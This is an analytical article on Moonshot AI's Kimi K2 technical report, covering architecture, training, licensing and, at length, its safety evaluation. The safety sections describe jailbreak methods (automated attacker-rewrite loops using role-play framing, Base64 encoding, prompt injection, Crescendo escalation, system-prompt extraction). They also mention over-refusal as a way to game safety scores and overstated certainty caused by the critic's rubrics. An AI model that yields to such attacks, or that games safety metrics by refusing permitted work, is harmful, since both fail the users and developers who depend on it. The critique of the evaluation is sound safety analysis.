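# The Kimi K2 Technical Report and Its Safety Evaluation

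## Kimi K2 and how it was trained

Kimi K2 is a large language model with about one trillion parameters, designed to use software tools and carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company whose backers include Alibaba, developed the model and released it on 11 July 2025. Yang Zhilin, a graduate of Tsinghua University, founded the company in 2023. Reuters, in *Moonshot AI Joins Big Chinese Open Source Wave* (2025), presented the release as an attempt to regain market position in China. According to InnovationAus' *China's Moonshot AI releases new open-source model*, Moonshot's Kimi app fell from third in China by monthly users in August 2024 to seventh by June 2025, after low-cost models from its rival DeepSeek drew attention away.

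The technical report, *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025), followed on 28 July 2025. It describes the model's design, training and test results, and lists 199 authors. The team posted a second version, with what they call "minor updates", on 3 February 2026.

K2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run or modify them, subject to a licence. It is not fully open. According to the European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers disclose, Moonshot AI published code for some aspects of training but not the entire pipeline, and has not disclosed the sources of the training text. Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K2*, presents two versions. Kimi-K2-Base has only been through pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Kimi-K2-Instruct was trained further to follow instructions and use tools.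 Moonshot calls this version agentic, meaning that it can work through a task in several steps, calling tools and acting on what they return. Neither version writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so the report compares K2 with other "non-thinking" models.

### More experts, fewer attention heads

K2 is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few process each token (a word or piece of a word). In 60 of its 61 layers, a small routing network sends each token to 8 of 384 experts, and one further shared expert processes every token. About 32 billion of the 1.04 trillion parameters, roughly 3 per cent, are active for each token. The amount of computation needed for an answer depends mostly on the active parameters, but the machine must hold all 1.04 trillion in memory.

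Moonshot took the template from DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that DeepSeek had released in December 2024, and changed the proportions.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts | 256 | 384 |
| Experts active per token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads per layer | 128 | 64 |

Bai and colleagues based their case for more experts on small-scale experiments in which they held the number of active parameters constant and varied the total. Models with more experts reached a lower loss (the error in predicting the next token) with the same computation. A model with 8 times as many experts as it used at once needed 1.69 times as much computation to reach a validation loss of 1.5 as a model with a ratio of 48, and a model with a ratio of 32 needed 1.15 times as much. DeepSeek-V3's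 ratio is 32, so by these results raising it to 48 saves about 13 per cent of the training computation. The team also tried a ratio of 64 but chose 48 because extra experts complicate the infrastructure.

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that weigh how much each earlier token bears on the current one. Moonshot cut their number to 64 in K2. In its experiments, doubling the number of heads lowered the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2 per cent, whereas going from 64 to 128 would raise the computation needed to run K2 on a text of 128,000 tokens by 83 per cent. An agent's working text fills up quickly with files, search results and the output of earlier commands, so for this model saving computation on long inputs mattered more than a small gain in accuracy.

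The largest run behind the attention-head decision used about 9 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. K2's pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁴, more than 3,000 times as many, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. The decision was therefore an extrapolation from much smaller runs, as such decisions generally are, because developers don't train a trillion-parameter model twice to compare proportions.

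### MuonClip

An optimizer is the rule that converts the errors on each batch of training text into changes to the weights. Most developers of large models have used AdamW, which sizes the change to each weight separately. Moonshot used Muon, an optimizer introduced by Keller Jordan and colleagues in 2024 that treats each weight matrix as a whole. For each matrix, Muon keeps a running total of recent gradients, the directions in which the weights should move to reduce the error. It then uses an iterative procedure (Newton–Schulz) to make the singular values of this total roughly equal. The resulting update is similar in size in every direction the matrix can act on, whereas AdamW's updates tend to concentrate in a few directions. Moonshot also scaled Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's and shrank all weights slightly at each step.

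Muon appealed to Moonshot because it let a model learn more from each token, at a time when good human-written text was running short. In Moonshot's earlier work on Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, Muon had clearly beaten AdamW with the same data and computation. But *QK-Clip* (Su, 2025), a post by one of the technical report's authors, recounts that the team hit a "stumbling block" when it took Muon past 100 billion parameters, because attention logits exploded.

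In each attention head, two weight matrices turn every token's internal representation into a query vector and a key vector. The attention logit for a pair of tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by a constant. A softmax function then converts the logits into shares of attention that add up to one. If a single logit grows much larger than the others, nearly all the attention goes to one token. Very large logits usually come with unstable training, in which the loss spikes and the run sometimes diverges.

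The reason Muon should be more prone to this is less certain. A logit can be no larger than the product of the sizes of the two representations and the query and key matrices. Normalisation keeps the representations bounded, so runaway logits must come from growth in the matrices. Bai and colleagues hypothesise that Muon's evened-out updates are more likely to line up with directions in which a matrix is already strong, strengthening them further. Since a logit multiplies queries by keys, growth in the two matrices compounds. They checked one part of this on Moonlight, whose weights did spread over more directions under Muon than under AdamW, but they present the whole explanation as a hypothesis.

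Two existing remedies did not suit. Capping the logits directly leaves the underlying query-key products free to keep growing. Normalising queries and keys requires the full key matrices, and K2's type of attention, multi-head latent attention, saves memory by never building them in full when the model runs. Moonshot's answer, QK-Clip, acts on the weights. Muon together with QK-Clip makes up MuonClip, and one training step goes as follows:

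1. Muon updates all the weights as usual.
2. For each attention head, the training program looks up S, the largest logit that the head produced on the current batch. The network has already computed this number, so the check costs little.
3. If S is 100 or less, the program leaves the head alone. If S is above 100, it computes a factor γ = 100/S.
4. It multiplies the head's query weights by √γ and its key weights by √γ.

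Suppose a head in an ordinary attention layer reaches a maximum logit of 400. Then γ is 100/400 = 0.25, and √γ is 0.5. The program halves the head's query and key weights, which reduces the maximum logit to 0.5 × 0.5 × 400 = 100. Every other logit in that head falls by the same factor, so a 40 becomes a 10. This doesn't change the logits in other heads.

The rescaling needs one adjustment for K2's attention. Part of each key carries information about position, and all the heads in a layer share it, so shrinking it would also affect heads that don't need it. The program therefore leaves that part of the key unchanged and multiplies the corresponding part of the query by γ. It multiplies the rest of the query and key, which belong to the single head, by √γ each, so both parts of the logit still shrink by a factor of γ.

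The evidence on clipping comes from runs of three sizes. In a model with 53 billion total and 9 billion active parameters, trained with Muon and no clipping, the maximum logits soon passed 1,000. In a pair of small models with 3 billion parameters, one of them clipped at a much stricter threshold of 30, the loss curves were practically the same, and clipping did no statistically significant harm on downstream tasks. In K2 itself, the maximum logits climbed to 100, stayed there, and began to fall on their own after about 30 per cent of training. In the first 70,000 steps, 12.7 per cent of the heads triggered the clip at least once, and none did after that. K2's unsmoothed loss curve shows no spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens.

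This is good evidence that QK-Clip bounds the logits and does little damage, but weaker evidence that K2 would have failed without it. Moonshot did not train a trillion-parameter model without QK-Clip, and the published plot for the 53-billion-parameter run shows the logits climbing but does not show the loss becoming unstable.

Other developers have adopted the method. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report of another large model, describes the same clipping step adapted to a different kind of attention, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) documents support for MuonClip in a widely used training library. Liu, Wang and Luo (2026), in *Musec*, object that this kind of clipping must be adapted to each architecture and does not directly address instability in every component of the model. They propose instead to limit the largest singular values of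 Muon's running total, which would work the same way with any attention design.

### The pre-training text

The 15.5 trillion tokens cover web text, code, mathematics and general knowledge. Bai and colleagues wanted to get more out of the best material without repeating it, so they had a language model rewrite it passage by passage in different styles and from different perspectives. They then checked that each rewrite kept the original meaning. They tested this method on an early version of K2 with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model answered 23.76 per cent correctly after ten training passes over the original text, 27.39 per cent after ten passes over a single rewrite, and 28.94 per cent after one pass over each of ten rewrites. In the actual training run, they rewrote each large collection at most twice. They also rewrote mathematical documents as study notes and translated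 mathematical texts into English.

Most of this training used passages of 4,096 tokens. Near the end, Moonshot trained the model on 60 billion tokens in passages of 32,000, then extended its context window to 128,000 tokens with an existing technique called YaRN.

### Manufacturing examples of tool use

Web text contains few records of someone working through a task with software tools, one call after another, so Moonshot generated them in a three-stage pipeline.

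In the first stage, the team collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, all written for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. It then had language models invent more than 20,000 others by dividing broad fields, such as financial trading or robot control, into particular applications and specifying tools for each.

In the second stage, the team generated thousands of agents, each with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and a selection of tools. The team then generated tasks for each agent, ranging from simple to complex. Each task had a rubric that specified the criteria for success, the expected patterns of tool use and the points at which to check progress.

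In the third stage, the agents attempted the tasks. Language models played users with different personalities and ways of talking. A simulator replaced the tools. It returned plausible results, tracked what earlier calls had changed, and introduced some randomness so that calls could fail or only partly succeed. Another language model judged each attempt against the rubric, and the team discarded the attempts that fell short. The team used the remaining tens of thousands of examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses.

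A simulated tool returns only a language model's prediction of what the real tool would return. Moonshot acknowledges this limit, and for programming it used real sandboxes, which are isolated environments that execute the code and run the project's tests. Outside programming, much of K2's training in tool use relied on one model to simulate the tools and another to judge the results. The technical report credits the synthetic data with "significant improvements" in tool use but doesn't compare K2 with a model trained without it, so the size of the effect is unknown.

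### Reinforcement learning

After imitation, Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Scoring is simple when a program can check the answer. Moonshot assembled mathematics and science questions with known answers, logic puzzles, and programming problems with tests. It kept only mathematics, science and logic problems that were moderately difficult for the model, since the model learns little from questions it always or never gets right. For software engineering, Moonshot turned GitHub issues and proposed code changes into exercises with executable tests, and ran them on a system that could handle more than 10,000 sandboxes at once.

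Some tasks needed more than one kind of check. A program could verify that a reply had the requested length, but a language model had to judge whether it met subtler instructions. Moonshot added a separate check for replies that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction, and trained another model to look for factual claims that the material at hand didn't support. The collection also included adversarial safety prompts.

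For each question the model gives several answers, and the method compares each answer's reward r with the average reward r̄ for that question. If p is the probability that the model gave to an answer before the update and p′ the probability after it, training minimises the average of

(r − r̄ − β log(p′/p))²

where β is a constant. The expression is zero when log(p′/p) equals (r − r̄)/β. An answer with an above-average reward should thus become more probable, one below average less so, and a larger β keeps the changes smaller. Moonshot also penalised answers that overran a length limit set for the type of task, and mixed in hand-picked examples so that the model would not forget what it had already learned.

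No program can check an essay or a piece of advice, so K2 served as its own critic. One copy of the model wrote several responses, and another ranked them by comparing pairs against written rubrics. Moonshot first trained the critic on collections of human and other preferences. A model rewarded by its own judgement could drift towards whatever it happens to like, so Moonshot kept retraining the critic on answers to the checkable problems, where the right verdict was known. Bai and colleagues maintain that this improves the critic's judgement of open-ended work. This is plausible, but they report no experiment that isolates the effect, and skill at spotting a wrong proof may not carry over to spotting poor advice.

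### Results in July 2025, and the models that followed

On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in Python projects, K2 solved 65.8 per cent of the problems in a single attempt with tools, compared with 38.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 72.7 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, it scored 53.7 per cent, the highest of the seven models tested. It averaged 66.1 on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service with tools, and scored 76.5 on ACEBench, another test of tool use.

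The table in Bai and colleagues' report shows that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 beat K2 on ACEBench, with a score of 80.1, and that Claude Opus 4 beat it in two of the three τ²-Bench domains. Their discussion nonetheless says that K2 substantially outperformed every other model on these tests. *Born To Be Agentic*, an independent summary of the release, also puts K2 second on ACEBench and rates its performance against closed models as middling overall. K2's ACEBench score calls for some caution because Moonshot modelled its data pipeline partly on the method ACEBench's creators used to build the test, so K2's training may have resembled the test more closely than its rivals' training did.

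These results date from mid-2025, and Moonshot has since replaced the model several times. It released an updated K2 in September 2025 and K2 Thinking in November, followed by K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes it as a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that also handles images. The newest is K3.1 Pro, a further-trained K3 announced in October 2026, whose weights were available by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

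## Safety training and the red-team results in the report

The adversarial safety prompts in K2's reinforcement learning began as a set that people wrote by hand to cover common risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. A model that refuses a dangerous request when it comes plainly may still answer when the user wraps it in a story or claims an academic purpose. Prompts that get round a model's refusals in this way are called jailbreaks. To produce them in quantity, Bai and colleagues set up a loop of three models:

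1. An attack model repeatedly rewrites the prompts to draw an unsafe answer, for instance as role-play, a literary narrative or an academic discussion.
2. The target model answers.
3. A judge model reads the exchange and decides, using a rubric for that task, whether the attack got past the target's safeguards. The verdict is a plain success or failure.

The team describes this loop among the tasks with checkable rewards, so the verdict presumably served as the reward, though they don't say so explicitly. They also don't give the number of prompts, name the models that acted as attacker and judge, or measure how much the training changed K2's behaviour. A model can score perfectly on this kind of verdict by refusing everything. K2's training in helpfulness would have discouraged this, but the technical report doesn't measure how often K2 refuses harmless requests.

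### The critic's rubrics

Safety also appears among the qualities that Moonshot wanted K2's critic, the copy of the model that ranked open-ended answers, to encourage. The critic worked from three core rubrics, which Bai and colleagues present as the fundamental values of their assistant:

- **Clarity and relevance.** The answer should be succinct, address what the user wants, and give a single clear choice when the user asks for one.
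- **Conversational fluency and engagement.** The answer should keep a natural dialogue going and suit its tone to the context.
- **Objective and grounded interaction.** The answer should stick to the substance of the request, without flattery or commentary on the question.

Two stricter rules forbid the model from opening with a compliment or explaining why its answer is good. None of the five rubrics covers harm or when to refuse. Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction, which may cover safety, but Moonshot has not published them.

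Bai and colleagues warn that this scheme may favour answers that sound confident even where the matter is ambiguous, so K2 "may occasionally overstate certainty". They attribute this partly to a ban on disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and partly to the preference for a single decisive answer. The ban on hedging is not among the two strict rules they list, so the published rubrics are probably incomplete. The weakness affects safety when users rely on the model for medical, legal or financial advice, because sounding too certain can do harm there even without a jailbreak.

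### How Moonshot tested the model

Red-teaming means testing a model with prompts designed to make it behave unsafely. Moonshot generated its prompts and analysed the responses with Promptfoo, an open-source tool. Each test combines a plugin and a strategy, according to Promptfoo's *Architecture*. The plugin generates prompts for one type of unsafe content or behaviour, such as hate speech, and the strategy determines how those prompts reach the model. Another language model then grades the response.

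Moonshot used 47 plugins in five categories, which follow the groups in Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*.

| Category | Plugins | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | Hate speech, self-harm, radicalisation |
| Criminal | 11 | Chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime, copyright violations |
| Misinformation | 11 | Hallucination, specialised advice, political opinions |
| Privacy | 5 | Exposure of personal data directly, through a database or by social engineering |
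| Security | 11 | Malicious code, extraction of the system prompt, discovery of available tools |

The results cover five strategies. "Basic" sends the prompt unchanged. Base64 encodes it as a string of letters, digits and symbols. Prompt injection adds text meant to override the model's instructions. In an iterative jailbreak, an attacking model revises the prompt after each failure until a version works or it reaches a limit. Crescendo spreads the attack over a conversation that starts harmlessly and gradually escalates. Base64 is missing from the list of strategies in the test settings, although it has a row in every category of the results.

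The team paired every plugin with every strategy and generated three prompts for each pair, or three in each language if the pair worked in both English and Chinese. The default in Promptfoo's current documentation is five tests per plugin. Bai and colleagues say they used three prompts because model output is random. Using three different prompts samples more of the possible attacks, but it doesn't measure how often K2 would answer the same prompt safely one time and unsafely the next.

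People reviewed the results in several rounds, and one reviewer handled all the cases in a given test set, which keeps the standard consistent within that set. But Bai and colleagues don't define a test set. If each set held one model's answers, a strict reviewer for one model and a lenient one for another would produce a gap between the models' results. Bai and colleagues also don't report how often reviewers disagreed, or whether reviewers knew which model had written an answer.

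Moonshot ran the tests on Kimi-K2-Instruct and three other open-weight models: DeepSeek-V3 (the March 2025 version), Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers.

### The results

The Kimi K2 Technical Report gives a passing rate for each combination of category and strategy, which is the percentage of test cases in which the model's response counted as safe. Under plain prompts, all four models passed at least 90 per cent of cases in every category except security, where K2 passed 77.84 per cent and Qwen3 90.09 per cent. The models' passing rates differed more under the two most elaborate strategies, iterative jailbreak and Crescendo.

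| Passing rate (%) | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Iterative jailbreak** | | | | |
| Harmful | 92.16 | 66.67 | 72.55 | 74.51 |
| Criminal | 57.57 | 21.21 | 25.76 | 53.03 |
| Misinformation | 63.97 | 53.97 | 84.13 | 69.84 |
| Privacy | 76.67 | 100 | 93.33 | 96.67 |
| Security | 43.90 | 60.97 | 43.90 | 78.04 |
| **Crescendo** | | | | |
| Harmful | 64.71 | 64.71 | 80.39 | 86.27 |
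| Criminal | 56.06 | 31.81 | 42.42 | 59.09 |
| Misinformation | 85.71 | 55.56 | 88.89 | 84.13 |
| Privacy | 96.67 | 100 | 96.67 | 100 |
| Security | 68.29 | 87.80 | 68.29 | 87.80 |
| **Unweighted mean of all 25 results (not a Moonshot figure)** | 84.0 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 89.1 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that K2, without optimisation for particular tests, had a "relatively higher" passing rate than the other models in "some complex cases". Their example is harmful content under iterative jailbreak, where K2 is almost 18 points ahead of Qwen3. K2 also leads on criminal content under the same strategy, but it still gave an unsafe response in more than 40% of those cases.

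The conclusion is accurate but selective. K2 has the highest passing rate in two of the ten results for the two elaborate strategies and the lowest or joint lowest in five. K2 averages 70.6 over those ten results, about level with DeepSeek-R1 at 69.6 and well behind Qwen3 at 78.9. Bai and colleagues give no averages and do not mention Qwen3's overall lead.

An average of all 25 results is crude because it gives a category with 5 plugins the same weight as one with 11. Over the harmful, criminal and misinformation categories alone, K2 averages 85.2, Qwen3 86.9, DeepSeek-R1 81.4 and DeepSeek-V3 75.0. Most of the gap between K2 and Qwen3 in the overall average therefore comes from privacy and security, where K2 is weaker.

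Bai and colleagues also draw conclusions about the strategies in the technical report. They write that passing rates under Base64 "generally approached or reached 100%", and infer that encoding had little effect on the models' robustness. The description holds for privacy, where every model scored 100, but not for security, where K2 and DeepSeek-V3 each scored 82.93 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.41. High scores under Base64 also may not reflect robustness, because a model that fails to decode a request will usually give a harmless answer.

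The Kimi K2 Technical Report cautions that an elaborate attack can be weaker than a plain one, because a prompt may lose its original meaning after several rounds of rewriting. DeepSeek-V3's results are consistent with this. Its passing rate for security was 75.57 with plain prompts and 97.56 with prompt injection. The attack is unlikely to have made the model safer, so some passes under the elaborate strategies may reflect prompts that had lost their original meaning rather than sound refusals.

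### Which leads could be chance

Moonshot published percentages without the number of cases behind them, but most of those numbers can be worked out from the test design. The criminal category has 11 plugins, and six prompts for each make 66 cases. K2's 57.57 per cent fits 38 passes out of 66, and Qwen3's 53.03 fits 35. In the harmful category, eight plugins with six prompts each across two languages, plus one with three prompts in English only, would make 51 cases. K2's 92.16 per cent corresponds to 47 passes, and Qwen3's 74.51 to 38. The same method gives 30 cases for privacy and 41 for security.

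Some scores do not fit the apparent number of test cases. The clearest example is K2's 63.97 for misinformation under iterative jailbreak. The other three models' scores match whole numbers of passes out of 63, but 40 passes would give K2 63.49 and 41 would give 65.08. This may be a typing error, or K2 may have had a different set of cases. There also seem to have been more plain prompts than the stated design implies, since DeepSeek-V3's 99.62 for criminal content cannot come from 66 cases but does fit 263 passes out of 264. The team may have run the plain prompts again alongside each of the other four strategies.

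With so few cases, the choice of statistical method matters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, are generally much too narrow for small tests. Fisher's exact test avoids that approximation. It takes two models' passes and failures and gives the probability (p) of a split at least as uneven if both models had the same underlying passing rate. Applied to the inferred counts for K2 and its rivals, it gives these approximate results:

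| Comparison | K2's passes | Rival's passes | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, iterative jailbreak, against Qwen3 | 47 of 51 | 38 of 51 | 0.03 |
| Criminal, iterative jailbreak, against Qwen3 | 38 of 66 | 35 of 66 | 0.7 |
| Harmful, Crescendo, against Qwen3 | 33 of 51 | 44 of 51 | 0.02 |
| Security, iterative jailbreak, against Qwen3 | 18 of 41 | 32 of 41 | 0.003 |
| Privacy, iterative jailbreak, against DeepSeek-V3 | 23 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0.01 |

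K2's lead over Qwen3 on criminal content is three cases, which could easily be chance, but its lead over the two DeepSeek models there is far too large for that. The lead on harmful content is harder to attribute to chance, though a p-value of 0.03 is weaker evidence when Moonshot singled out the result from 25. The cases are also not fully independent, since several test the same plugin, so the true uncertainty is larger than calculated. By the same standard, K2's deficit in security is better established than its lead on harmful content.

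K2's training may explain why it did well on harmful content under the iterative jailbreak but badly under Crescendo, where its passing rate was 27 points lower. An iterative jailbreak works much like the loop that Moonshot used in training, in which an attack model kept rewriting prompts until they succeeded. Practice against that kind of attack should help most against the same kind in a test, and may help less against Crescendo. This explanation is consistent with Bai and colleagues' statement that they did not optimise for particular tests, because a method of attack can be familiar even when the prompts are new.

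Grading errors can also create a gap between models that a significance test cannot distinguish from a real one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes this point about attack success rates, the complement of passing rates. A judge may miss some successful attacks and count some failed ones as successes. If the frequency of these errors differs from one model to the next, the measured rates can differ even when the models are equally vulnerable. This can happen even if the same judge grades every model and is equally accurate overall on each. K2's style of answer may cause such errors, because Moonshot trained it to sound direct and confident while DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length, and a grader may misread one style more often than the other. Moonshot's human review should have caught some mistakes, but without published error rates the size of the problem is unknown.

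### What the tests covered

Bai and colleagues compared K2's abilities with those of four closed models, but their safety comparison includes no closed models. It therefore shows how K2 compared with other open-weight models in mid-2025, but not how far that group was from the best-protected systems. SPLX, a security firm, ran its own tests on K2 in its raw form and gave it a security score of 1.55 per cent.

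The technical report also gives results only by category. Within the criminal category, a failure on copyright counts the same as a failure on biological weapons. K2 failed 28 of the 66 criminal cases under iterative jailbreak, and the report does not break these failures down by plugin. The result would be much less alarming if most of them concerned copyright than if most concerned weapons.

Even a full breakdown of the weapons plugin results would show only how often the model goes along with requests. The plugins do not test whether its answers would enable someone to do what they otherwise could not, which is the purpose of a dangerous-capability evaluation. Moonshot reports no such evaluation for biology, chemistry or cyberattacks, and no safety tests on Kimi-K2-Base. It also does not state a passing rate, or any other threshold, that K2 had to meet before release. The technical report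 came out 17 days after the weights, so the first people to download K2 did not have these results.

The most awkward gap concerns tools. Bai and colleagues note that some plugins involve misuse of programming interfaces or calls to external tools. They write that these tests better suit "agent models with tool-calling capabilities" and may have limited relevance for "base LLMs". That caveat is fair for a model tested only through chat. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* similarly lists its security and access-control tests as not applicable to a foundation model on its own. That group includes all five of Moonshot's privacy plugins and seven of its eleven security plugins. A chat model with no database behind it has no customer records to leak, so a perfect privacy score is weak evidence that it would protect such records if it had access to them.

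But K2 can call tools, and Moonshot's launch post invites users to "Give Kimi K2 your tools and describe your task." The caveat therefore weakens the privacy and security results, and the tests don't cover the more relevant case, in which K2 can read files, run code and act on web pages that may contain hostile instructions. The caveat also doesn't fully excuse K2's low scores, since the other models took the same kinds of test and Qwen3 did much better on most of them.

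*K2-Horizon* (2026), a later technical report on an unrelated model family, describes a broader safety evaluation. It included 16,458 graded chat answers per model, compared with about 250 cases per model behind K2's iterative-jailbreak results. It also included 311 agent tasks in sandboxed browser, coding, file-system and general tool-use environments. Some of these tasks were malicious requests, some contained hidden instructions, and others were harmless, which helps to show whether a model is safe only because it is unhelpful.

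Moonshot nonetheless named the tool and every plugin, described the human review, and published a table of all 25 results for each model, including those in which K2 came last. Readers outside the company needed that table to check its conclusion about "complex cases" and to find that Qwen3 did better overall.

In the February 2026 revision, the accounts of the safety training loop and the red-team evaluation match the text that Bai and colleagues published in July 2025, except for the number of the footnote that links to Promptfoo. Base64 is still missing from the list of strategies, and K2's score for misinformation under iterative jailbreak is still 63.97.

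## Why Moonshot released the weights, and on what terms

Bai and colleagues write that they published both versions of K2, Kimi-K2-Base and Kimi-K2-Instruct, "to spur further progress in Agentic Intelligence" and to let others explore, refine and deploy the model at scale. In its launch post, Moonshot offers the Base version to researchers and builders who want full control over fine-tuning (further training for their own purposes), and the Instruct version to people who want a model they can use as it is. Moonshot doesn't discuss what it stood to gain in either document.

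### A developer's three reasons

One of Moonshot's developers was more candid in a personal essay, published in Chinese in July 2025. Kellogg's *fascinating blog by a developer on K2* contains extracts translated by ChatGPT, and *fast-following the Moonshot* (2025), a forum post about Chinese AI, includes a longer, looser translation. Both versions give the same three reasons for openness.

The first reason is reputation. The developer thought K2 would have drawn far less attention as a closed service, however good it was. The second is outside help. Within 24 hours of the release, other people had adapted K2 to MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, and made a compressed version that stores each weight in 4 bits. The developer writes that Moonshot didn't have the staff to do this itself.

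The third reason, to which the developer gives most weight, is that openness forces a company to meet a higher technical standard. A closed chatbot may use dozens of models, programs that sort requests by type, and hand-built workflows for each type, so users can't tell how much of the quality comes from the model. People who download weights get only the model and expect it to reproduce the published scores, so the company has to improve the model itself. The developer also argues that a start-up relying on hand-built workflows would lose to large companies that can pay product managers to refine every detail of the interface.

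This argument concerns capability, and safety is not among Moonshot's three reasons for releasing the weights. Releasing them also has a drawback for safety. The operator of a closed service can add filters that block dangerous requests and answers, but those filters don't come with downloaded weights. Unless the people who deploy an open model add their own filters, its safety depends entirely on its training.

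The essay gives one employee's view of the decision and is not evidence of how management made it. But the developer does recall that after the success of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, Yang Zhilin ended work on the earlier K1 models and put all of the company's resources into K2 and its successors.

### Commercial explanations from outside

Outside accounts tie the release to the same change of direction. According to KrASIA's *Is Kimi K2 strong enough to spark China's next "DeepSeek moment"?*, Moonshot had spent heavily on advertising to compete with ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which had more than 100 million monthly users by late 2024, but a start-up could not win that contest. DeepSeek then drew enormous attention with a strong open model, and smaller Chinese companies had to either build open models that solved hard problems or stop competing.

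Chen's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market* describes K2 as part of a wider move towards openness among Chinese developers, who hoped to work more efficiently and get more people to use their products. Reuters also reports a national motive, saying that open releases extend Chinese companies' influence abroad, which is likely to help China counter American efforts to limit its technical progress.

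A shortage of computing power is another explanation. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American, in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, that American export controls have left Chinese laboratories short of advanced chips. Publishing a model's weights lets other firms run it on their own machines, so it can spread further than its developer's hardware would allow, and the developer can still sell subscriptions and direct access. Chan was speaking about Kimi K3 in July 2026, when demand had forced Moonshot to stop taking new subscribers three days after the launch. His reasoning also fits K2, since KrASIA describes users complaining of slow and unstable responses from Moonshot's service after the 2025 release.

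These explanations are compatible with the official one, because every project built on K2 also spreads Moonshot's name. But Moonshot made the change soon after DeepSeek's success, which suggests that commercial pressure mattered a good deal.

It is less clear whether Moonshot would ever withhold a model because it was dangerous. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in November 2025, a member of the Kimi team reportedly said that the company might keep a future model closed if models became more dangerous. Moonshot's summary of the session, *Kimi Founder's AMA Recap*, omits that exchange. Even if the quotation is accurate, it was a passing remark and not a policy, and Moonshot later released the weights of the much larger K3.

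### The licences

K2's licence is a lightly edited version of the MIT License, a short, permissive licence common in software. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Modified MIT License* reproduces the full text, which gives anyone permission, free of charge, to use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the model, as long as copies include the copyright notice. Moonshot provides no warranty and accepts no liability for damage.

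Moonshot added one condition. A commercial product or service that uses K2, or anything derived from it, must prominently display "Kimi K2" on its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than US$20 million in monthly revenue. The thresholds apply to the product, so a large company could build a small product on K2 without displaying the name. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* suggests that the clause may reflect concern about American companies building on cheap Chinese models without disclosing it. That would also fit the developer's first reason, since Moonshot gains no reputation from a product if users don't know it is built on K2.

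Because of this condition, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison describes K2 as open weights but not open source. The clause does not meet the standards of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source.

The added clause concerns only attribution, and nothing in the licence restricts harmful uses. Someone who used K2 to write malware might break the law but would not break Moonshot's terms. A ban on harmful uses would do little to stop a determined criminal, but it could give Moonshot contractual grounds to act against a careless business.

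Moonshot changed the licence terms with K3. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Moonshot no longer calls the licence a modified MIT License and now requires some hosting companies to negotiate with it. This requirement applies to "Model as a Service" businesses, which sell access to models running on their own servers.

| | K2's added clause (July 2025) | K3's clause on hosting (July 2026) |
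|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Any commercial product or service using the model | Companies that run a Model as a Service business |
| Threshold | More than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue | More than 20 million dollars in total revenue over any 12 consecutive months, including affiliates |
| Requirement | Display "Kimi K2" prominently | Sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use |

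Both licences use a figure of 20 million dollars, but K3's threshold is far lower because it applies to annual revenue. K2's applies to monthly revenue, which is equivalent to 240 million dollars a year. The K3 clause also counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, so a large cloud company would need an agreement even if it earned almost nothing from K3 itself.

This complicates Chan's account of open weights as a way to use other companies' computers. Moonshot still wants those companies to host its models, but it has given itself a say in the larger companies' terms. Seven providers were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter when Willison wrote, most of them at Moonshot's price. The hosting clause protects Moonshot's business and, like K2's attribution clause, does not address misuse.

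### Weights first, safety results later

People who downloaded K2 on 11 July 2025 had Moonshot's launch post to go on. Its section on limitations lists three problems:

- K2 may produce too much text on hard reasoning tasks or when a tool is poorly defined, which can cut off its answer or leave a tool call incomplete.
- Its performance may drop on some tasks when tools are switched on.
- It builds complete software projects less well from a single prompt than within an agent framework.

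All three limitations concern performance. The red-team results appeared 17 days later in the technical report, where Bai and colleagues repeat the limitations almost word for word. Their list does not include K2's weak results on security or any other finding from their own safety tests.

Bai and colleagues don't say when the team ran those tests, so Moonshot may have known the results before the release, but the public did not. The order of publication matters more for an open model than for a closed one. If testers find a serious fault in a closed model, its developer can change the model for every user or withdraw it. Moonshot released improved K2 weights in September 2025, but it could not replace the July copies that other people already had.

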